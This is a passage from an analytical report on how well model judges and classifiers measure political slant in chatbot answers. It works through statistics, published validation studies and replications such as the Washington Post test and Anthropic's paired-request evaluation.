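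The neutrality judge matched the experts' final label on 86% of the new pairs. This appears to be the source of the 86% in Forum AI's announcement, which makes it sound like the level of agreement at which tuning stopped. If so, the figure is more trustworthy than the announcement suggests, because it was measured on new pairs, but it covers only the neutrality judge. The judge of political lean matched the experts on 78% of its test pairs, and the judge of factual claims on 74%. With samples this small, the 95% ranges are roughly 81% to 91% for neutrality and 70% to 86% for lean.

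A high percentage of agreement between a scorer and its panel, as between human raters, may only reflect how common neutral texts are. Across the four chatbots in *NewsBench*, an average of 22.5% of answers failed the neutrality check. If experts failed the same share, a scorer that passed every answer would agree with them 77.5% of the time.

Wilde and colleagues handle this problem well. They also report the judge's recall, the share of each category it recognises, averaged equally over passes and failures. The judge's average is 0.85, whereas a judge that passed everything would get 0.50. Neutral answers did not dominate their test set. Goldfarb and colleagues write that every pair that failed the neutrality check went on to the lean test, which had about 100 pairs, so about 100 of the 160 pairs probably failed.

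The judge's 86% is harder to compare with an expert's performance, because the white paper reports agreement between experts as an alpha (0.72) but uses other statistics for the judge. If 100 of the 160 pairs failed, an alpha of 0.72 means two experts gave the same verdict on about 87% of the pairs. Where they disagreed, a senior expert sided with one of them, so an average expert would have matched the final labels about 93% of the time. This comparison favours the experts, since their own verdicts helped to decide the labels. A fairer comparison would use a third expert whose verdicts did not count towards the labels.

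Forum AI also says that its tuned judges "massively outperform" ordinary language models. The published comparison behind this claim, in Goldfarb and colleagues' paper, is about source quality, not slant. The tuned judge agreed with experts on which sources were bad at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for two judges that coding agents had built without expert guidance. But the experts used their own definition of a bad source, which includes any commercial website, and the coding agents had to make up theirs. The result shows that a judge needs the experts' rules, but not how much tuning helps a judge of slant that already has them.

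### The choice of rating scale

A judge that matches a panel on one rating scale may not match it as well on another. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five language models score the same texts on 16 scales. The scales differed in their number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they were centred on zero, and whether they allowed decimals. The texts included 1,700 sentences from American news articles, which the models scored for political leaning.

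Jo and colleagues found that changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the scale's length on average across political leaning, sentiment and toxicity, which would be about eight points on the 84-point Ad Fontes scale. When they divided each scale into equal thirds for left, centre and right, one such change moved 13% to 15% of the news sentences into a different third. Adding a detailed rubric made no real difference, and longer reasoning made the scores only slightly more stable.

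Developers can't avoid this by choosing the scale that agrees best with their panel, unless they then test that choice on new texts. Jo and colleagues compared the models' left, centre and right labels with existing ones, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. For the same model and prompt, agreement differed by 0.09 to 0.23 between the best and worst of the 16 scales. The existing labels described the outlets that published the sentences, not the sentences themselves, so the levels of agreement are weak evidence of how good the models were. The differences still show how much a developer could raise its reported agreement by trying several scales and reporting only the best.

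Jo and colleagues recommend repeating a study's main analysis on at least one other scale. For a slant study, that means checking whether the chatbots stay in the same order and on the same side of the centre.

### Correcting a total for known errors

An imperfect judge can still give a good estimate of how many of a chatbot's answers are slanted if we know its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of slanted answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of neutral answers that it does not flag.

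Take 1,000 answers, of which 100 are slanted, and a judge with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It flags 90 of the slanted answers and, by mistake, 90 of the 900 neutral ones. Its total is 180, or 18%, when the true share is 10%. The following formula reverses the effect:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.18 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08/0.80, or 10%. It is common in medicine, where it turns the share of people who test positive into an estimate of the share who have a disease.

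The correction matters a lot for the *NewsBench* total. Wilde and colleagues don't publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately, but their average recall of 0.85 means that the two add up to 1.70. The table shows the corrected failure rate for different combinations of the two, given the observed rate of 22.5%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 95% | 25% |
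| 80% | 90% | 18% |
| 85% | 85% | 11% |
| 90% | 80% | 4% |

The reported failure rate of "almost a quarter" could therefore be about right or several times too high. The corrected figures assume that the judge makes errors at the same rate on ordinary answers as on the test pairs. Forum AI adds rarer kinds of answers to its tests, and if these are harder to judge than ordinary ones, the judge's specificity may be higher in normal use than in the test. Publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for a random sample of the 12,542 answers would resolve most of this uncertainty.

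The ranking of the chatbots is more reliable than the total. If the judge's error rates are the same for all four chatbots, the correction widens the gaps between them but doesn't change their order, with Gemini failing least often and Grok most often.

### Errors on the left and errors on the right

A single accuracy figure can also hide a judge that detects slant better on one side. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 lean left, 100 lean right and 800 are neutral. A judge correctly labels 90 of the left-leaning answers but only 60 of the right-leaning ones, and labels everything else neutral. It is 95% accurate, with 950 correct labels, but it finds 50% more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones even though the chatbot gave equal numbers of each.

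Validation studies should therefore report how often the scorer misses left-leaning texts, how often it misses right-leaning texts, and how often it mistakes each for the other. Estimating these rates precisely takes many examples from both sides. If a scorer recognises seven out of eight right-leaning answers, its true sensitivity to them could be from about 53% to 98%. The *Clash of Languages* forms have only five to nine opposing passages each, so estimates based on them are also imprecise.

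Wilde and colleagues report the precision of the judge of political lean, meaning the share of its labels that are correct. It is 0.81 when common categories count for more and 0.72 when left, right and "no clear lean" count equally. The judge is evidently less precise on one or more of the rarer categories, but the averages don't show which, and Wilde and colleagues don't give separate error rates for left and right.

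This makes Forum AI's ratios less certain than they look. In the white paper, ChatGPT's non-neutral answers leaned left 15.5 times as often as right. For example, 310 left-leaning answers and 20 right-leaning ones would give that ratio. If the judge had mislabeled 5% of those 310 answers as right-leaning, the counts would have been about 294 and 36, and the ratio about 8.

Judge errors are much less likely to explain the direction of ChatGPT's lean than its size. If the 330 answers had been split equally between left and right, the judge would have had to mislabel 145 of the 165 right-leaning answers as left-leaning to get the same count. A judge that bad at recognising right-leaning answers would be unlikely to find that Grok leaned right four times as often as left. Forum AI's experts would therefore probably agree that ChatGPT leans left, but they could well arrive at a ratio other than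 15.5.

### Combining a few human scores with many machine scores

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general way to correct machine scores in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. Researchers run the scorer on every answer and have a panel score a small random sample of the same answers. The estimate of the average slant is

scorer's average on all answers + average of (panel's score − scorer's score) on the sample

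Suppose a scorer gives 10,000 chatbot answers an average of −5, where negative scores mean left. A panel scores a random 200 of them, and its scores average four points further right than the scorer's. The corrected average is −5 + 4, or −1. If the differences between panel and scorer have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the scorer's scores have a standard deviation of 8, the margin of error is about 0.7 points. The chatbot leans slightly left by the panel's standard, and most of its apparent slant came from the difference between the scorer and the panel.

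If the researchers had averaged the panel's 200 scores without using the scorer, the margin of error would have been about 1.1 points. To reach 0.7 with human scores alone, the panel would have had to score nearly 500 answers. How much the scorer improves precision depends on how closely it matches the panel. A poor scorer leaves the estimate unbiased but makes it less precise, and if its errors vary more than the panel's scores do, the panel's average alone would be more precise. Later versions of the method give a poor scorer less weight.

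The sample has to be drawn at random from the answers being measured. A correction based on ChatGPT's answers may be wrong for Grok's, since the scorer might make different errors on the two chatbots' styles. Comparing four chatbots this way would take four samples of perhaps 200 answers each, or 2,400 ratings from a panel of three. That is a lot of work for a small research group, but not for a company like Ad Fontes, which already employs panels every day.

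The method corrects the scorer towards the panel, whether or not the panel is right. Where facts are available, they can show which of the two was wrong. Wilde and colleagues had senior fact-checkers review more than 200 claims that Forum AI's judge had called false and its experts had accepted. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim had a real problem that the experts had passed over. One chatbot, for example, wrote that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some were still in force. A correction based on the experts' labels would have counted all these cases as the judge's mistakes.

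## Whether a check made on news carries over to chatbot answers

A scorer that has passed all the tests so far on news articles might next be used on chatbot answers, which the panel never rated. Ad Fontes uses its own model to score new articles from outlets it has already rated, not chatbot answers.

### What changes between an article and an answer

| | News article | Chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|
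| Source | A named outlet and usually a named author | No outlet or author |
| Topic | Editors choose it | The user chooses it |
| Frame | The writer sets it | The user's question often sets it |
| Arguments | A report of events, or a case for one side | Often points for each side, with hedges |
| Silence | The outlet skips the story and leaves nothing to rate | The chatbot refuses, and the refusal is itself a text |
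| Versions | One published text | A new text each time someone asks |

Of the three factors Ad Fontes analysts consider, comparison changes the most between news and chatbots, because it includes the choice of stories. That choice matters a lot in news. Dutta and colleagues found that ABC, CBS and NBC spend about three quarters of their news time on crime and miscellaneous subjects, the two least partisan categories, which partly explains why the three networks score as neutral. A chatbot can't lean this way when its users choose the topics. Omissions within an answer still count, and they are easier to check than in news because testers can ask ten chatbots the same question and see what each one leaves out.

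The other two factors, political position and language, still apply, but it is less clear whose they are. If a question mentions "illegal immigrants" and the answer repeats the phrase, a panel may rate the answer as right-leaning when the chatbot only copied the user. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of questions that differed only in such terms. The answers shifted toward the side whose terms the question used, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three commercial models.

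Testers have to decide whether to show raters the user's question, a decision that rating news never required. Raters who see the question can allow for phrases the answer copied from it and can tell whether the answer addressed what the user asked. But a loaded question may affect how they read the answer.

Answers that cover both sides are another unfamiliar kind of text for a scorer trained on news. If an answer gives four strong arguments for a policy and four weak ones against it, a scorer that counts phrases may score it as neutral. Model judges can misplace such answers too. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges agreed closely (kappas of 0.84 to 0.91) and clearly separated a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced sample answer. However, they did not place the balanced one exactly at the centre.

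Macmillan-Scott and colleagues excluded refusals from the slant scores and analysed them separately, but excluding refusals can leave an unbalanced sample. When the prompt described the user, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable answer only 59% of the time, and it failed more often for conservative users than for liberal ones. An average of the remaining answers therefore over-represents liberal users.

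### Recognising the outlet instead of the slant

A classifier can do well on news without learning much about slant. Most articles from an outlet lean the same way, so the classifier can recognise the outlet's style and give the outlet's usual label. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, using 34,737 articles from 73 outlets. AllSides had labelled each article left, centre or right, and only about 3% of the articles had a different label from their outlet. A classifier that always identified the outlet and gave its usual label would therefore be about 97% accurate.

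Baly and colleagues removed the names of outlets and authors from the text, then trained BERT, a small language model from Google. They varied the training data but always tested the model on the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, trained on articles from all the outlets, including the 12 in the test | 79.8% |
| BERT, trained only on articles from other outlets | 36.8% |
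| The same, with extra training to ignore the outlet's style | 51.4% |
| Always giving the most common label | 41.7% |

BERT did worse on unfamiliar outlets than a rule that gives every article the same label. In a separate experiment, it correctly identified which of 73 outlets had published an article for 80% of articles, so the style alone was usually enough to identify the outlet.

The extra training used articles in groups of three. The first two had the same lean but came from different outlets, while the third came from the same outlet as the first but had a different lean. BERT learned to give the first two similar embeddings and to move the third away, which made the outlet's style useless for predicting lean. Adding information about each outlet's Twitter followers raised accuracy from 51% to 72%. But the follower information alone gave 63% accuracy, and chatbot answers have no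 comparable information.

For a news classifier, a chatbot is an unfamiliar outlet writing in an unfamiliar genre. If the chatbot's prose resembles that of one news agency, the classifier may give all its answers that agency's usual score. Each chatbot's scores could then be off by a different amount, and even the ranking of chatbots could be wrong. Accuracy on outlets left out of training is a minimum test for such a classifier, and accuracy on held-out articles from the training outlets can't replace it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) makes the same point about fake-news detectors: a test on texts from the training collection gives a biased estimate of performance elsewhere, and neither a larger model nor a larger collection of the same kind removes the bias.

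Model judges are less exposed to this problem because they don't need to learn from outlet labels. But their training data probably includes plenty about the reputations of news outlets, so careful researchers hide the outlet's name. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) withheld it from both GPT and the human raters. The outlet's style can still give it away, as the BERT experiments show. Dutta and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o was relying on memory by comparing television segments from before and after October 2023, when its training data ended. Its scores correlated with human ratings about equally well in both periods (0.92 and 0.94). The agreement therefore didn't depend on remembering particular broadcasts, although GPT-4o could still have recognised a familiar programme.

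### When the texts differ less

Analysts' ratings are less reliable when texts differ little in slant, and a scorer's correlation with true slant falls for the same reason, even if the scorer is just as accurate on chatbot answers as on news. If its errors are unrelated to the slant of the text, the correlation is

*r* = σ(slant) / √[σ(slant)² + σ(error)²]

where σ is a standard deviation. Take a scorer with a typical error of 5 points, which is what the four-point average error at Ad Fontes implies. If the true slant of news articles has a standard deviation of 12 points, the correlation is 12/√(144 + 25), or 0.92. If chatbot answers vary by only 3 points, it is 3/√(9 + 25), or 0.51.

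If scores follow a bell curve, this scorer puts two randomly chosen articles in the right order 87% of the time, but two chatbot answers only 67% of the time. Giving every chatbot answer the true average score would produce a typical error of 3 points, compared with the scorer's 5.

Averages of many answers are still useful. With 400 answers from each of two chatbots, the margin of error on the difference between their average scores is about 0.8 points, if the scorer's errors are independent and any offset is the same for both chatbots. A validation study should report the scorer's error in points and how widely the texts vary in slant, since the correlation depends on both.

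### A strong result on television news

Dutta and colleagues found one of the closest published matches between a model judge and human raters. Three trained research assistants rated 250 television segments, each about five minutes long, on an 11-point scale. GPT-4o agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with one another, with average kappas of 0.87 and 0.88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its scores correlated at 0.92 with the raters' average. Four other models, including Grok and DeepSeek, matched the raters about as well, so the result doesn't depend on the politics of a single model.

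This is good evidence that model judges can score partisan television. It doesn't necessarily apply to chatbot answers, partly because of how the researchers chose the segments. They divided GPT-4o's 0-to-100 scale into ten bands and sampled as equally as they could from each. That is a sensible way to test the whole scale, but it gives extreme segments far more weight than they have on air. Only nine of the 86,131 segments that GPT-4o scored fell in the most liberal band.

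The correlation formula gives a rough idea of how much the correlation falls when texts vary less in slant. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29 points, so a correlation of 0.92 implies a typical error of about 12. On texts whose slant varies by only 8 points, the same error would give a correlation of about 0.55. This assumes that errors are the same size across the scale. They are probably smaller for a weather report, but they could be larger for an answer that weighs two sides of a dispute. Agreement within the middle bands would be a better guide to chatbot answers than agreement across all ten bands.

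Partisan slant is also easier to recognise on television than in chatbot answers. On Fox News, 70% of segments supported Republican views and 62% criticised Democratic ones. Chatbots seldom attack a party unless a user asks them to. Their slant is more likely to lie in which arguments they include and how much weight they give each one, so a judge that is excellent at noticing attacks can still miss an omitted argument.

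### Human checks on chatbot answers

Some studies have directly compared model judges with people on chatbot answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues rated 200 answers themselves and compared their consensus with the median score of three model judges. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* compared its three volunteers' ratings of 100 answers with the average score of three model judges. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), two master's students rated 50 pairs of answers about international conflicts, half sampled uniformly and half chosen because two model judges had disagreed about them.

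| Study | Texts | Judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | Answers from open-weight models | *r* = 0.85 | – |
| *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* | Answers to users who gave an identity and an opinion | *r* = 0.63 | – |
| *Poli-Bias* | Uniform sample | κ = 0.69 | κ = 0.81 |
| *Poli-Bias* | Pairs on which judges disagreed | κ = 0.24 | κ = 0.67 |

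The figure of 0.63 probably understates the judges' usual performance, because the researchers deliberately tested the condition in which the judges agreed least with one another. The two rows for *Poli-Bias* show that on the disputed pairs, agreement between the two people fell only moderately, while agreement between the people and the judge (a Claude model) collapsed. The disputed pairs were harder for everyone, but that doesn't explain most of the judge's decline. A test set of mostly easy answers would have hidden this weakness.

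The correlation of 0.85 is also limited because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took all 200 answers from open-weight models. Correlations between pairs of judges were 0.70 to 0.79 on those models' answers, but only 0.44 to 0.62 on answers from the three commercial models, made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The human check therefore covers the answers on which the judges agreed most, and leaves out the developers whose chatbots are among the most widely used. The commercial models' answers may vary less in slant, which would lower the correlations even if the judges were equally accurate. Only human ratings of those answers can settle whether this is the explanation.

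Some chatbots' answers may also be harder to rate than others. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated how strongly 100 answers from six models endorsed limiting a right. They gave exactly the same score to 56% of the answers overall, but to only 18% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had only 11 answers in the sample, so the 18% is two matches, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Eleven answers are too few to conclude that GPT-4o's are harder to rate, but the gap is a good reason to report agreement separately for each chatbot and to collect enough answers to do so.

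### The choice of questions

A chatbot's average slant score depends on which questions it is asked, even if every answer is scored correctly. Suppose its answers average −1 on plainly worded questions and −8 on emotionally charged ones. Its overall average is −1.7 if a tenth of the test questions are charged and −4.5 if half are.

OpenAI found this kind of pattern in its own models, which stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show any sign of political bias. The figure is low partly because most people aren't asking about politics, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles the political questions it does get.

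Slant scores also depend on the topic, the question's premises and the answer format. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, changing the contested terms moved answers about the war in Gaza by 1.10 points, but answers about immigration by only 0.28. Building a political assumption into the question moved answers by 1.14 points on average, more than changing the terms did. When the seven open-weight models answered in both multiple-choice form and free text, the two results fell on the same side of the scale in only about 71% of cases.

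A tester with a fixed budget usually learns more from asking new questions than from repeating old ones. Suppose that a chatbot's slant varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 4 points, and from run to run on the same question with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of its average is

SE = √[4²/*Q* + 2²/(*Q* × *k*)]

for *Q* questions and *k* runs of each. Twenty questions with five runs each give a standard error of 0.92 points, while 100 questions with one run each give 0.45. Both designs require 100 answers. A few repeats are still needed to find out how much the chatbot varies from run to run.

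### The Washington Post test and its replication

For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published in *The Washington Post* in June 2026, Schaul (2026) put 30 questions from the earlier Stanford and Dartmouth study to six models through their developer interfaces. He told them to use no more than 30 words, write at a 9th-grade level, avoid the first person and not "give the essay a title". He labelled each answer by hand according to whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives the results for four of the developers.

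| Developer | Left only | Both | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI (Grok) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google | 7% | 93% | 0% |

Schaul also had each model answer every question five times and used a small OpenAI model to label the repeats. Its labels matched his own in 98% of cases, and the shares stayed fairly stable. OpenAI and Google told the *Post* that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use its products.

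A blogger then repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The judge's labels matched 178 of the *Post*'s 180, and using the *Post*'s instructions produced similar results. The blogger then removed parts of the design one after another.

| Design | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
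| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The blogger kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule excluded, for example, a question about whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources, since few Republicans would recognise "yes" as their party's view.

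Excluding questions doesn't change what a chatbot writes, so the last step shows the effect of selection alone. The percentages fit 150 answers before the exclusion and 95 after it (five answers to each of 19 questions). GPT-5.5 therefore gave left-only answers in 15 of the 95 remaining cases and in 36 of the 55 that the blogger excluded, or 65%. Nineteen questions are also too few to estimate its share precisely. If GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers to three of them every time and never to the others, the 95% range for its share on similar questions would run from about 3% to 40%.

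There is a reasonable case for the *Post*'s design. All the models received the same instructions, and the questions came from published research, so Schaul couldn't choose ones that suited a story. A short answer shows which arguments a model keeps when it can't include them all. The word limit doesn't force a model to take one side, since Google's model covered both in 93% of its answers. If a chatbot gives both sides in long answers but drops the conservative one whenever space is short, it has a lean that users might want to know about.

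In the replication's favour, few people ask for 30 words at a 9th-grade level, and a question with almost no support in either party isn't a fair test of partisan balance. Google's model got a "both" for offering an argument in favour of conquest, which doesn't make it a better guide to American politics. Small changes in the instructions may also have unexpected effects. The blogger found signs that the word "essay" alone encouraged one-sided answers, perhaps because essays usually argue for something, though the difference was within the margin of error. The replication isn't fully realistic either, because companies give their chatbots their own instructions, which a test without any instructions leaves out.

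The replication's design is better for a claim about what ordinary users see. But its figure of 15.8% makes GPT-5.5 look more balanced than it was, because an answer counts as "both" even if it clearly prefers one side. When the blogger had model judges rescore the same 95 answers more strictly, 73% showed at least some preference for the left. On a third measure, overall political leaning, 67% were left of centre, though only about 11% were solidly left. Of Claude's answers, 30% showed some preference for the left. GPT-5.5 leaned further left than Claude in every version of the test, so their ranking is much more secure than the size of either one's lean.

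The match on 178 of 180 labels did not carry over to longer answers, even though the chatbots, questions and labels stayed the same. A 30-word answer either includes an argument or leaves it out, but an answer without the limit may mention a conservative argument in half a sentence and then dismiss it. A second judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with only 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's initial labels across all the versions, and most of the disputes were over answers without the word limit. The blogger reviewed 20 of the disputed labels and sided with GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.

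### What a transfer test needs

Researchers need human ratings of chatbot answers to find out whether a scorer works on them. One workable design uses four chatbots, ten topics, four questions on each topic and three wordings of each question (one in the left's terms, one in the right's and one as plain as possible). That makes 480 answers, or 1,440 ratings from panels of three. If the differences between scorer and panel have a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin of error on each chatbot's offset is about 0.9 points. It will be somewhat wider if errors on the same topic are similar.

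The sample also has to cover the kinds of answer that news lacks: refusals, answers that present both sides, and texts that argue for one side at the user's request. If some of these are rare, researchers can add extra examples, as Forum AI does, and then weight each kind by its share of real use in the overall figure. They should include long and short answers and several runs of some questions. Some prompts should also include information about the user, since chatbots can adapt their answers to it.

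If the researchers tune the scorer on any of these answers, they should reserve at least one whole chatbot and several whole topics for the final test, as Baly and colleagues did with whole news outlets. If they withheld answers at random instead, the scorer could pass by recognising the style of chatbots it was tuned on.

The results are most useful when researchers report them by chatbot and by type of answer. If a scorer places one chatbot two points too far left and a second one point too far right, its overall error may look small, but it will show a three-point gap between two chatbots that the panel rates the same. Developers also replace their models several times a year, and a new version may write longer answers or refuse less often, so each major release needs at least a small new sample of human ratings.

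## Errors that comparison with raters or other models can miss

Premise 4 is that a scorer's remaining errors do not run in one direction. Suppose a chatbot's answers about firearms all use the phrase "gun safety laws", and the chatbot, the scorer and all three panellists treat it as politically neutral. Half the public hears it as the Democrats' name for gun control and places each answer four points further left than the panel does. The other half agrees with the panel, so the public's average is two points further left than the panel's. The panellists agree with one another and with the scorer, but the score is two points too far right as a measure of how the public sees the answers.

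Scoring more answers doesn't help. Suppose the scorer also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, its average score for the chatbot is exactly 0, and the public's average is −2.

| Number of answers | Random error in the average | Offset | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 2 | −2.2 to +2.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.0 to +1.0 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.4 to +0.4 |

The range still includes the public's −2 with 20 answers but clearly excludes it with 500. Correcting the scorer with a random sample of panel scores would change nothing, because the panel and the scorer agree.

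This kind of error can also distort comparisons between chatbots. If one chatbot uses the phrase in 80% of its answers and another in 20%, their average scores are 1.6 and 0.4 points too far right, so the gap between them is wrong by 1.2 points.

### A balanced answer that scored left

The three model judges in *PoliticsBench* may have had an offset like this. They scored answers from −100 (entirely right) to +100 (entirely left), and gave a deliberately balanced answer an average of 15.5. Their scores had a standard deviation of only 1.6, although the researchers had picked Grok as the furthest right, a GPT model as the furthest left, and Claude as a judge in between.

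Seven of the eight chatbots in the study averaged between 25 and 39, and Grok averaged −8, which makes Grok look the most neutral. If the balanced answer marks the true centre, the seven averages shift to between 9 and 23, and Grok's shifts to −23, about as far from the centre as that of the most left-leaning chatbot.

One answer is too little evidence for such a correction, and the researchers themselves decided that the answer was balanced. The offset may also come from the scoring formula. The judges rated ten traits, five counted as liberal and five as conservative, and "nuanced pragmatism" appears to be one of the liberal traits. If so, an answer would score further left for weighing both sides carefully.

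### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) checks its grader mainly against other models. The evaluation has 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the chatbot helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

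Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers. Refusal rates ranged from near zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

To check the grader, Anthropic compared its verdicts on even-handedness with those of two other models.

| Second grader | Same verdict on a pair | Correlation between the chatbots' overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | above 0.99 |
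| GPT-5 | 92% | 0.86 |

Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in an evaluation that Anthropic calls similar. Anthropic concludes that the models were "substantially more consistent than human raters" and that the results did not depend strongly on the choice of grader.

Chance could account for much of the 92% agreement, because most pairs passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 90% of them on average across the six chatbots. If GPT-5 passed the same share, the two would agree on 81% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.57. The correlation of 0.86 is based on only six chatbots, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.98, and Llama 4's very low score (66%) strongly affects the correlation.

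When grading Llama 4, GPT-5 passed the near-refusals mentioned earlier and also pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure. Anthropic suggests that Claude gave more weight to whether the two answers were comparable in substance and presentation. Part of the difference between the graders may be technical. Claude's grades use the probability it assigns to each verdict, while GPT-5's use only the verdict, so Anthropic could not match their thresholds exactly.

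Anthropic acknowledges that other graders might give different scores. The test mostly covers US politics and single replies to short prompts, and it counts every topic equally, whatever its importance to voters. Claude, Grok and Llama also ran with their developers' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without them.

Another problem is that Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed by much the same standard that the grader applies. If that standard overlooks some kind of imbalance, Claude may show that imbalance in its own answers and miss it when grading. This is different from Claude favouring its own answers. The overall results show little sign of such favouritism, since Claude scored Gemini and Grok slightly above itself.

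### Why models can agree more and be right less often

Two graders can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. The invented graders below agree at the rates Anthropic reported between human raters and between Claude and GPT-5.

| | Pairs that both graders misjudge in the same way | Each grader's independent errors | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | none | 8% | 85% | 92% |
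| Two models | 15% | 4% | 92% | 82% |

The models agree more often because they make fewer random errors, but they are less accurate because they share a blind spot. Without the blind spot, they would be 96% accurate and still agree on 92% of pairs. Anthropic's figures therefore don't show whether its model graders are better or worse than people.

The raters' disagreements may not all be errors, since a liberal and a conservative can judge the same two essays differently. Two models that agree may both have missed a difference that matters to readers.

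Researchers usually look for errors where judges disagree, as Anthropic did with Llama 4. Errors that all the judges share occur where they agree, so someone also has to read a random sample of those cases, including the pairs that every judge passed.

### Judges that differ on how much but not on where

*Clash of Languages* used a version of Anthropic's grading procedure on 2,419 pairs of passages that chatbots had written for and against various positions. Three judges graded every pair. Google's Gemini rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% even-handed. These two judges agreed on roughly 88% of pairs, but their kappa was only 0.28.

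The researchers read 12 of the pairs that Gemini flagged as imbalanced and GPT did not, and agreed with Gemini's rating on 11. In several, the chatbot listed the arguments against a position and then rebutted each one, or wrote a balanced essay when asked for one side. GPT did not flag such pairs because both answers contained plenty of text. The third judge, Cohere's Command-A, apparently applied the refusal scale in reverse, since its refusal scores correlated negatively with both other judges' scores.

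All three judges found the most imbalance on gender, immigration and climate change, and all three judged that the chatbots argued better for the "pro" side, such as support for environmental policies, than for the "against" side. The judges could share the same error, but a count of refusals also supports their finding. The researchers searched for refusals with lists of phrases, checked the matches by hand, and found 2.86 times as many on the "against" side as on the "pro" side, although three of the 11 chatbots accounted for most of the refusals.

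*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports a similar result for encyclopedias. Four models rated articles about 1,394 politicians from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, which Grok wrote. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%, yet all four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia on average.

This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge's standard. But all four models almost certainly learned from Wikipedia, and they may all treat its style as the standard for neutral writing. Vlahos and colleagues removed their Wikipedia-inspired definition of neutrality from the instructions and got the same label 86% of the time, though changing the instructions can't remove what the models learned in training.

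### Nine judges, about two votes

Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

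*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem, since the most closely correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Kohli estimated that people did better, with ten people worth four to six votes, depending on the dataset.

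These were not political texts, and errors about slant may be more strongly or more weakly correlated. The formula also misses a constant offset like the one in *PoliticsBench*, because such an offset does not change a correlation. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) provides some direct evidence of a shared political error. All three models it tested softened strong political judgements towards neutral, so comparing their scores with one another would understate the softening.

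Agreement between two judge models still helps rule out the possibility that a result comes from one model's quirks. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judges gave the same label to 93.9% of 27,828 answers. Nearly all the main results held when the researchers used either judge alone, and the exceptions involved small samples or small effects. However, both judges could be wrong about the same answers.

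### When a name changes the rating

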